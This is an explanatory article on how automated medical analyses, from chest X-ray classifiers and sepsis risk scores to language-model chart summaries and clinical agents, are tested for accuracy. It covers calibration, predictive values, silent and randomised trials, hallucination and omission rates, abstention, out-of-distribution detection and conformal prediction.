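# How automated analyses in medicine are checked for safety and correctness

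## What is an automated medical analysis, and what does it mean to check one?

An automated medical analysis is a result that software produces from patient data, such as a finding on a scan, a risk score, the outline of an organ, a drug dose, or a summary of a patient's record. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, meaning that developers fitted it to large numbers of past cases. A growing share consists of language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to text or other data.

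All of these systems make mistakes, and the people who rely on them need ways to find them. System validation tests a system on many cases to estimate how often it is right. An output check tests a single result, before or after anyone uses it. Hospitals need both because a system with an excellent record can still be wrong about an individual patient.

### The main kinds of system

An image classifier reports which abnormalities a medical image contains. One such product, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, marks 29 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied its use on 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to suspicious images so they could read those first.

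A risk score turns a few facts about a patient into a probability. For deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, the facts might be age, sex, the result of a blood test called D-dimer, any earlier clot, active cancer, and whether some other diagnosis is at least as likely. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used those six facts from the records of 6,087 patients to build five models. They treated any probability above 2% as a suspected clot, and set the threshold that low because a missed clot can kill.

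Laboratories use software to release routine blood results. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, a rule-based system compares each thyroid result with expected ranges and the patient's own earlier values, among other things. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final version released 77.8% of specimens automatically and sent the rest to staff. The median turnaround fell from 122 minutes to 89. Machine-learning models can do the same job. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes one that passed 88% of reports in testing. However, a pass rate measures how much work the software saves, and a laboratory could raise it by loosening its criteria.

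In radiotherapy, an oncologist outlines the target and the healthy organs around it on a scan, and the treatment plan depends on these outlines. Errors in them are a major source of uncertainty in treatment, according to *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review. Software can now draw a first version for the oncologist to correct. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared two oncologists' outlines of the prostate target on the Dice scale, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical shapes. Their hand-drawn outlines scored 0.78 against each other, and the outlines they corrected from the software's version scored 0.89. Although the oncologists agreed more when they used the software, their corrected outlines were generally no closer to a consensus reference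 than their hand-drawn ones.

Language models summarise medical records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, now an old model, which could take in so little text that it sometimes read only two notes. In one summary, it described a heart valve narrowing as moderate when it was severe according to the cardiology note.

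A language model can also act in several steps, and developers then call it an agent. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real specialist consultations. An agent had to search the record, order tests or prescribe drugs, and write up its plan, which took an average of 27 operations per task. The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single try, but only 28% on all three tries. Newer models have appeared since that test in May 2026, but the gap between the two figures still matters for checking, because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time.

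### How a generated text goes wrong

A hallucination is content in a generated text that its sources do not support. An omission is relevant content that the text leaves out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are harder to find. To look for hallucinations in a summary of a health record, a checker can take each statement and search the record for support. An omission leaves no statement to start from, so the checker has to read the whole record, decide what matters, and see whether the summary covers it.

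Omissions also seem to be the more common fault. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous content. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, though a source note had recorded it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the doctors' original notes and found omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%. This gap is much narrower, probably partly because the physicians in Kahl's study wrote down whatever struck them.

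The hallucination rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters counted it as a hallucination when a model named a brain complication of liver disease that neither doctor had mentioned. The model had inferred it from the confusion and cirrhosis the doctors did mention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that counting every unstated claim as a hallucination greatly overstates the rate. Other errors can't be defended as inferences. The same phone-call summaries sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial note-writing products documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

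### Accurate on average

Three questions about these systems are easy to confuse: whether the system is accurate on average, whether this result is right for this patient, and whether using the system leaves the patient better off. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article on digital pathology, argues that evidence on one question cannot substitute for evidence on the next.

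Average accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of them have the condition.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 495 | 585 |
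| Negative result | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A doctor with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, the chance that the result is right. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The test is wrong about only 5% of healthy people, but there are 99 healthy people for every sick one, so false positives far outnumber true ones.

The negative predictive value is 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. About one negative result in 940 is wrong, compared with more than five in six positive results, so a negative result from this system is far safer to accept. But the value is high mostly because the disease is rare. Even a program that labelled everybody healthy would have a negative predictive value of 99%. The system also misses ten people, a tenth of everyone who is ill. They may well go home, whereas a false positive usually leads to another test that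 reveals the error.

Predictive values change with how common the disease is in the population, even when the system stays the same. In the thrombosis data, 19% had a clot. If the share with the disease were similar among the 10,000, at 20%, about 82% of positive results would be right and one in 39 negative results would be wrong.

The 15% is not unusual for screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that 14.9% of the women German radiologists called back for more tests without AI support had cancer, compared with 17.9% with it. These percentages are based on the radiologists' decisions rather than the software's own flags, but they are calculated the same way.

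### Right for this patient

Models with the same average performance can disagree about an individual patient, as the thrombosis models did. Researchers often summarise the performance of such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Three of the five models had the same AUC, 0.84, but they put one patient's probability of a clot at 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%. With the threshold at 2%, only the third model would count this patient as a suspected case. For another patient, the five models' estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the threshold and would have led to the same decision.

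Part of the spread comes from poor calibration, which means that stated probabilities don't closely match observed frequencies. Two of the five models were clearly poorly calibrated. But even good calibration describes only groups of patients. With a well-calibrated model, about 36 of every 100 patients with a score of 36% have a clot, but a doctor cannot tell from the score which patients those are. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* points out that most risk models give a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is for the individual.

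### Better off for having used it

In the chest X-ray trial, the alerts cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the alerts. Time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with them and 46 without, a difference well within chance. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. In earlier work by members of the same team, radiographers read the X-ray immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Staff could see the software's markings in both arms of the newer trial, so it tested only the reordering of the queue and doesn't show whether patients benefit from having the software at all.

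An accurate model can still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have gained most lose their treatment and die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look better than before. The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start acting on it, then acting on it has changed nothing.

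Few studies measure benefit to patients. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, some with thousands of patients, and found none that measured patients' health.

### What counts as the right answer

Every figure so far depends on knowing the correct answer. In practice, researchers compare a system's output with a reference standard, the best available answer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. Some of these standards are weak or poorly documented. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 datasets used to test eye-image software. Of these, 17% had each been labelled by only one person, and the number of labellers was not stated for about a third.

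Adding more labellers does not always settle what the correct label is. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) uses the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The diagnosis depends partly on whether these cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, so someone has to look at a smear and decide which cells are plasma cells. The cells vary along a continuum, and experienced haematologists disagree about the borderline ones, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. A model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's habits, while labels decided by majority vote don't record which cells were borderline. Gitau concludes that 94% accuracy on such labels means 94% agreement with a particular consensus. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since plasma cells may be only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear and a model can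 score well while missing many of them.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where labels are very uncertain, a real expert may score no better than someone labelling at random, so comparing software with doctors means little. Labels can also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. *TRIAGE* notes that if doctors have historically underdiagnosed a disease in some group, a system that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group.

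Gitau also argues that being correct here means coherence with a professional standard, not correspondence with an independent reality. That seems too strong for diseases that become evident over time. The expert reviewers in the X-ray trial judged 5,783 of the software's nodule flags to be false, yet 150 lung cancers were later found in that group. The flags may still have been wrong about a nodule, since a tumour can show up as some other abnormality or not at all. But the panel's verdict and the patient's eventual diagnosis are different standards, and a system can pass one while failing the other. According to *The problem with the ‘truth’*, even the traditional standard for endometriosis, surgery with or without tissue analysis, is in doubt.

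### Where a check can take place

The first thing to check is the input. The Beijing laboratory withholds a thyroid result, regardless of its value, if the analyser reports a clot, bubbles or too little blood. For images, the equivalent checks cover the scanner and how the sample was prepared, because a model can return a confident answer on a kind of image that its developers never tested.

The useful signal inside the system is its own uncertainty. Gitau describes a cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. Software often reports only the more likely label. It could instead abstain, giving no result and referring the cell to an expert, but this works only if the probabilities are reliable.

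Another program or a set of rules can check an analysis's output against other information. For example, the thyroid system compares a new value with the patient's previous value if the previous one is no more than 60 days old. Similarly, a program can check each sentence of a summary against the patient's record.

In human review, a clinician examines the result and can change or reject it, as when an oncologist redraws an outline. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result with too little scrutiny. Some systems skip human review for some results, as the thyroid system does for about three in four specimens.

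The last opportunity to check an analysis comes later, when results are compared across many cases. In the X-ray trial, the software and the human report disagreed on 28,261 images, 30% of the total, and experts reviewed 26,505 of them. Such comparisons can also reveal drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters a system's performance over time. But they depend on a disagreement, and 33 of the 558 people with lung cancer in the trial had X-rays that both the software and the radiologist had called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 177 days.

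## How is a system tested before use, and does the result carry over to new patients?

Developers can test a system in stages, from old records to real care. A retrospective test uses past cases with known answers, first from the developer's own hospital and then from others. In a silent trial, the system analyses current patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. In a prospective study of live use, clinicians see the results and researchers record what happens. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients' care includes the system. The later stages cost more, and many systems reach hospitals without them.

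### Tests on old records

A retrospective test is quick and can cover many patients. Researchers in Singapore used the records of 224,666 patients at one hospital to build the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, which estimates an emergency patient's risk of dying. They then tested it on the records of another 42,676 patients. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, report that it predicted deaths within 30 days better than the triage categories nurses already used. It also did better than the Korean triage scale on Korean records. But no nurse had acted on these scores, so the tests could not show whether using them would help patients.

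The test cases also have to be new to the system. Developers normally set aside some of their records for testing and train the system on the rest. If one patient's images are in both sets, the system may do well just by recognising the patient. Li and Wang (*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 2026) therefore want developers to divide the data by patient before selecting any images. Even if no patient is in both sets, the test cases come from the same hospitals, scanners and staff as the training cases.

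### The Epic sepsis model

Tests at other hospitals can show that a model performs worse than its developer reported. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, far below Epic's own figure. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) recall in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

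Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some warnings probably came after the doctor had noticed the problem. Other outside tests of the model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

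In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version performed better than the first at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

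| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Most alerts were false at every site. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores for such patients, so the study excluded them. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

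In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### Why accuracy falls at a new site

Differences between patients explain some of the variation. The sepsis model did worse in Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only large specialist hospitals. Their patients tend to have more complicated illnesses, and fewer than half of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

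A model's results can vary with the equipment used to capture the images, even for the same patient. Li and Wang describe a model that analysed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells twice. Its AUC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs. Training with varied colours raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960.

A system's accuracy can also depend on who takes the image. S-Detect, a program built into Samsung ultrasound machines, labels lumps in the thyroid gland as possibly benign or possibly malignant. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 operators scan the same five patients. Eight were medical students, three were junior doctors and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each operator chose the frame for the software to analyse. The software's accuracy averaged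 71% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and it was not clearly higher for the experienced ones.

Five patients are too few to estimate how accurate S-Detect is in general; an accuracy of 40% means two correct answers and 100% means five. But the experiment shows that the software can classify the same lump differently when different people scan it. Only one patient had cancer, and the software labelled that lump correctly in 15% of scans. A program that called every lump benign would have been right 80% of the time. After seeing the software's answer, operators changed 11 biopsy recommendations, seven of them from right to wrong. Many earlier studies of S-Detect could not have revealed the problem, because experts had taken the scans and picked the best images.

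Labels can differ between sites, as they did for sepsis, and they can also limit which patients enter a study. Many thyroid models are trained on lumps that surgeons removed, because a laboratory can then diagnose them firmly. Most people with a thyroid lump never have surgery, so a model that is accurate for surgical patients may be less accurate for people having a first scan.

A system can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't predict it reliably in use. Antibiotic orders were partly a shortcut in Epic's first model. Shortcuts are hard to spot in a retrospective test because the test cases usually contain them too.

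### Silent trials

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original records, its AUC was 0.90. They then ran it on new patients for about five months without showing clinicians its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

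The main cause of the weaker result on the new patients was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. They then retrained the model on both groups and tested it on a third, where its AUC was 0.91. It caught 97% of the blocked kidneys in that group and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

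A retrospective test on the same JPEG files would never have revealed this fault, which in live use would have caused false warnings about healthy kidneys. A silent trial also prevents predictions from changing treatment and becoming self-fulfilling, because clinicians don't see them. For the same reason, the trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the predictions or whether patients would benefit.

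No formal guidance exists for silent trials, and researchers report them in very different ways, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, said in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that silent trials should eventually become mandatory.

### Live use and randomised trials

Clinicians who see a system's results may act on them, which can distort the measurement of accuracy. The second Epic model was already sending alerts during the four-site study. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and the patient had received antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm might be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably small.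 A silent test would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not switch them off. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the alerts saved lives.

A randomised trial can answer that question. The chest X-ray trial described earlier switched its alerts on for randomly chosen days, and the Swedish MASAI trial compared breast screening with and without software support. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that such a trial is impractical for the Singapore triage score. Emergency patients often cannot give consent, and two senior doctors would have to certify each exception, which could delay care. They instead support a six-month silent trial followed by monitored use. But most of their practical objections apply to randomising individual patients. Randomising days or whole departments might avoid some delays, though it could still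 raise questions about consent.

Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published trials reported a positive result on their main measure. That measure is often not a health outcome. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites an earlier review of 39 trials, in which only a third reported how patients responded to treatment and 59% were each run at a single centre. Trials with unfavourable results may also be less likely to be published.

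Few commercial products have gone through a trial of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the devices' names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registrations from the FDA's summary pages and looked for papers from those trials. They found registered trials for 34 devices and published papers for 12. Only three devices were evaluated with a main measure that directly concerned patients' health, such as deaths, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute.

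The true number is probably higher than three. A trial that a hospital ran after clearance would not appear in the FDA's summary, and the researchers did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also left out trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. But even 30 devices would be only about 2% of the total. The FDA clears most devices on evidence that they are equivalent to an older product, so manufacturers have little need to run such trials.

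Independent testing is also scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 products that analyze eye images, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. Seven of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

The size of a test limits what it can show. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices, and fewer than half of them had a reported sample size. The median reported sample size was 300.

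A system that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases.

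If a system makes no errors on 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. A system with that error rate would make about 930 errors on the 93,326 images in the chest X-ray trial. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, a test needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

The cases counted have to be ones in which the error could occur. A system can miss a disease only in people who have it. If 1% of people have the disease, a test on 30,000 people includes only about 300 who are ill, and detecting the disease in all of them rules out only miss rates above 1%. Repeated measurements of the same patient don't count as separate cases. The 20 ultrasound operators made 100 scans of only five patients. The reference standard also has to be more accurate than the system, since an expert panel that is wrong once in 100 cases cannot confirm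 an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Testing generated text

A summary or clinical note can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, so testers often check each sentence separately. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues used a language model to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes.

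Fifty doctors took part in the checking. Two of them checked every sentence of each note for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant omissions. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
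| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

The percentages look small partly because there are so many sentences. The same figures amount to about one major hallucination in every five notes and nearly two major omissions in every three notes. The omission rate is also calculated over every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk, so the share of relevant information omitted must be higher than 3.45%.

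Small changes to the procedure had large effects. Between two versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. In another experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. Major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. A hospital that changes its prompt therefore needs to test the system again. The drop in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. The team also compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompt may do less well on new consultations.

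### Testing a series of decisions

When a system makes several decisions about one patient, a correct final answer can hide dangerous earlier steps. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such steps by replaying 300 cases in stages. The cases came from a Chinese cardiology department, an American hospital database called MIMIC-IV and a set of teaching cases called ASCENT. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether to send the patient home.

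A language model rated every decision for possible harm. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The researchers used these human ratings to calculate the final rates. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the share with at least one decision that risked moderate or severe harm was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital, 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The most common fault in the Chinese hospital's cases was leaving out an urgent action.

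OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision. A test of final diagnoses alone would have missed these decisions. The rates describe possible harm, since no patient received the recommended care. The results include no equivalent figure for the patients' own doctors, so they do not show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary practice.

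Harm is also hard to rate consistently. In a pilot, ten annotators judged whether the same 50 errors risked moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians.

The researchers also tested whether feedback could help the system recover from an error. They took 150 first errors and let the same system continue from each one under different conditions. When told only that the decision was rejected and asked to reconsider, the system fixed 24.8% of the errors. When given an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reason for it, the system fixed 73.6%.

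But new, unrelated safety problems appeared within the next two stages after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. Only 39.6% of the corrected runs had the error fixed, an acceptable next decision and no new safety problem. Few of the corrections were themselves risky, but the systems seem to have kept relying on corrections that new test results had made out of date. A clinician who corrects such a system should therefore also check its next few decisions.

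## Can a system tell when its own output is unreliable?

Most classifiers and risk scores attach a probability to each result, and a language model will state one if a user asks. Some wrong results have probabilities as high as the right ones. A hospital needs to know how many before it releases the confident results and sends only the doubtful ones to a clinician.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, researchers sort results into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its results that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of results in each bin:

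ECE = Σ (results in bin ÷ all results) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 51 (85%) right. It answers another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate, at 90.4%, but it was overconfident and its ECE was 0.094. GPT-4o had the worst ECE, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social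 and preventive medicine. Chance variation among the 100 questions in each specialty tends to raise these averages, because the formula counts gaps between confidence and accuracy as positive in both directions.

Good calibration does not show which individual results are wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open language models on 1,810 medical questions. The model with the best discrimination, the small Llama-3.2-3B, was among the worst calibrated. Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination, since developers can rescale the probabilities using past cases. Rescaling normally keeps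 the results in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination.

### Abstention

A system that abstains releases a result only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and refers every other case to a clinician. The hypothetical figures below are for 1,000 scans, 100 of which the system would get wrong.

| Threshold | Results released | Errors among them | Error rate | Scans referred | Referred scans the system had right |
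|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 200 | 124 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 | 405 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% removes 19 more errors from the released results. It also gives clinicians another 300 scans to read, 281 of which the system had already got right. Boie and colleagues point out that no threshold is best for every use, because the choice depends on how much harm an error does and how much work the staff can take on.

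A hospital also has to estimate the error rate among results above the threshold, and a strict threshold leaves few cases to estimate it from. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tests a statistical method on photographs of skin lesions and on tissue slides. The method guarantees a minimum accuracy for the released results, with a small chance of failure that the user chooses. Beyond a certain point, rejecting more images lowered the accuracy that the method could guarantee, because too few test images remained. The method could guarantee a higher accuracy with 10,000 tissue images than with 1,000.

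### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image

Abstention works only if confidence is low where errors are likely. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise instruments in videos of human gallbladder surgery. When it labelled an instrument in these videos as a grasper, its average confidence was 79%. They then gave it frames showing different instruments, taken from robotic kidney surgery on pigs. It labelled some of these instruments as graspers too, with an average confidence of 94%.

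A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probabilities therefore compare the available labels with each other and don't measure whether the image resembles the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network is almost always confident about inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network sets negative internal values to zero, which divides the possible inputs into regions within which each label's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an image's values by a larger and larger number eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a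 confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that real images have a maximum brightness, so their values can't grow without limit. The theorem therefore explains only part of the problem in medicine. In the surgical example, the network's internal features for the pig-surgery instruments were close to those for graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the network used the "grasper" label for any instrument that didn't clearly belong in another category.

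Developers can train a network to give low confidence on artificial inputs far from the real data, as Hein and colleagues did. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a label and proves that, far from the training data, this label's probability is higher than the others'. Neither approach guarantees low confidence on an image that looks much like the training images but shows a different disease.

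### Detecting unfamiliar and poor-quality images

A separate detector can compare a new image with the training images and stop the analysis if they differ too much. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images. Some of the images were unfamiliar but related to the training data, such as scans of stroke patients for a network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector based on the network's confidence also accepted 92% of these unfamiliar ones. A detector called ViM, which also uses the network's internal features, accepted 49%. The best detector accepted 12%. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images at several layers of the network.

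The 12% is probably optimistic, because the researchers had tuned this detector on examples of unfamiliar images. The detector also seems to respond mainly to differences in colour and equipment. It did much worse on cells from a different cancer when the slides came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training slides. It might therefore flag slides from a hospital's new scanner but miss a patient's unexpected disease.

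Poor image quality can also go unnoticed. In the surgical videos, the best detector had an AUC of only 0.65 for telling smoky frames from clear ones, probably because a network trained to recognise instruments keeps little information about the background. Direct quality checks, such as the Beijing laboratory's checks for clots and bubbles in blood samples, avoid this problem because they don't rely on the network's features.

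### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, with the set large enough to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier that produces probabilities. For example, a hospital might use 99 calibration cases, which are past cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training, and allow a 10% chance that the set misses the right diagnosis.

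1. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score, which is high if the classifier considered the true diagnosis unlikely. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis.
2. Rank the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and a fraction would be rounded up.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis, and output each diagnosis whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

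If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the classifier gives a skin lesion a 55% probability of being a harmless mole, 30% melanoma, 10% a benign keratosis and 5% something else. The output is then "mole or melanoma".

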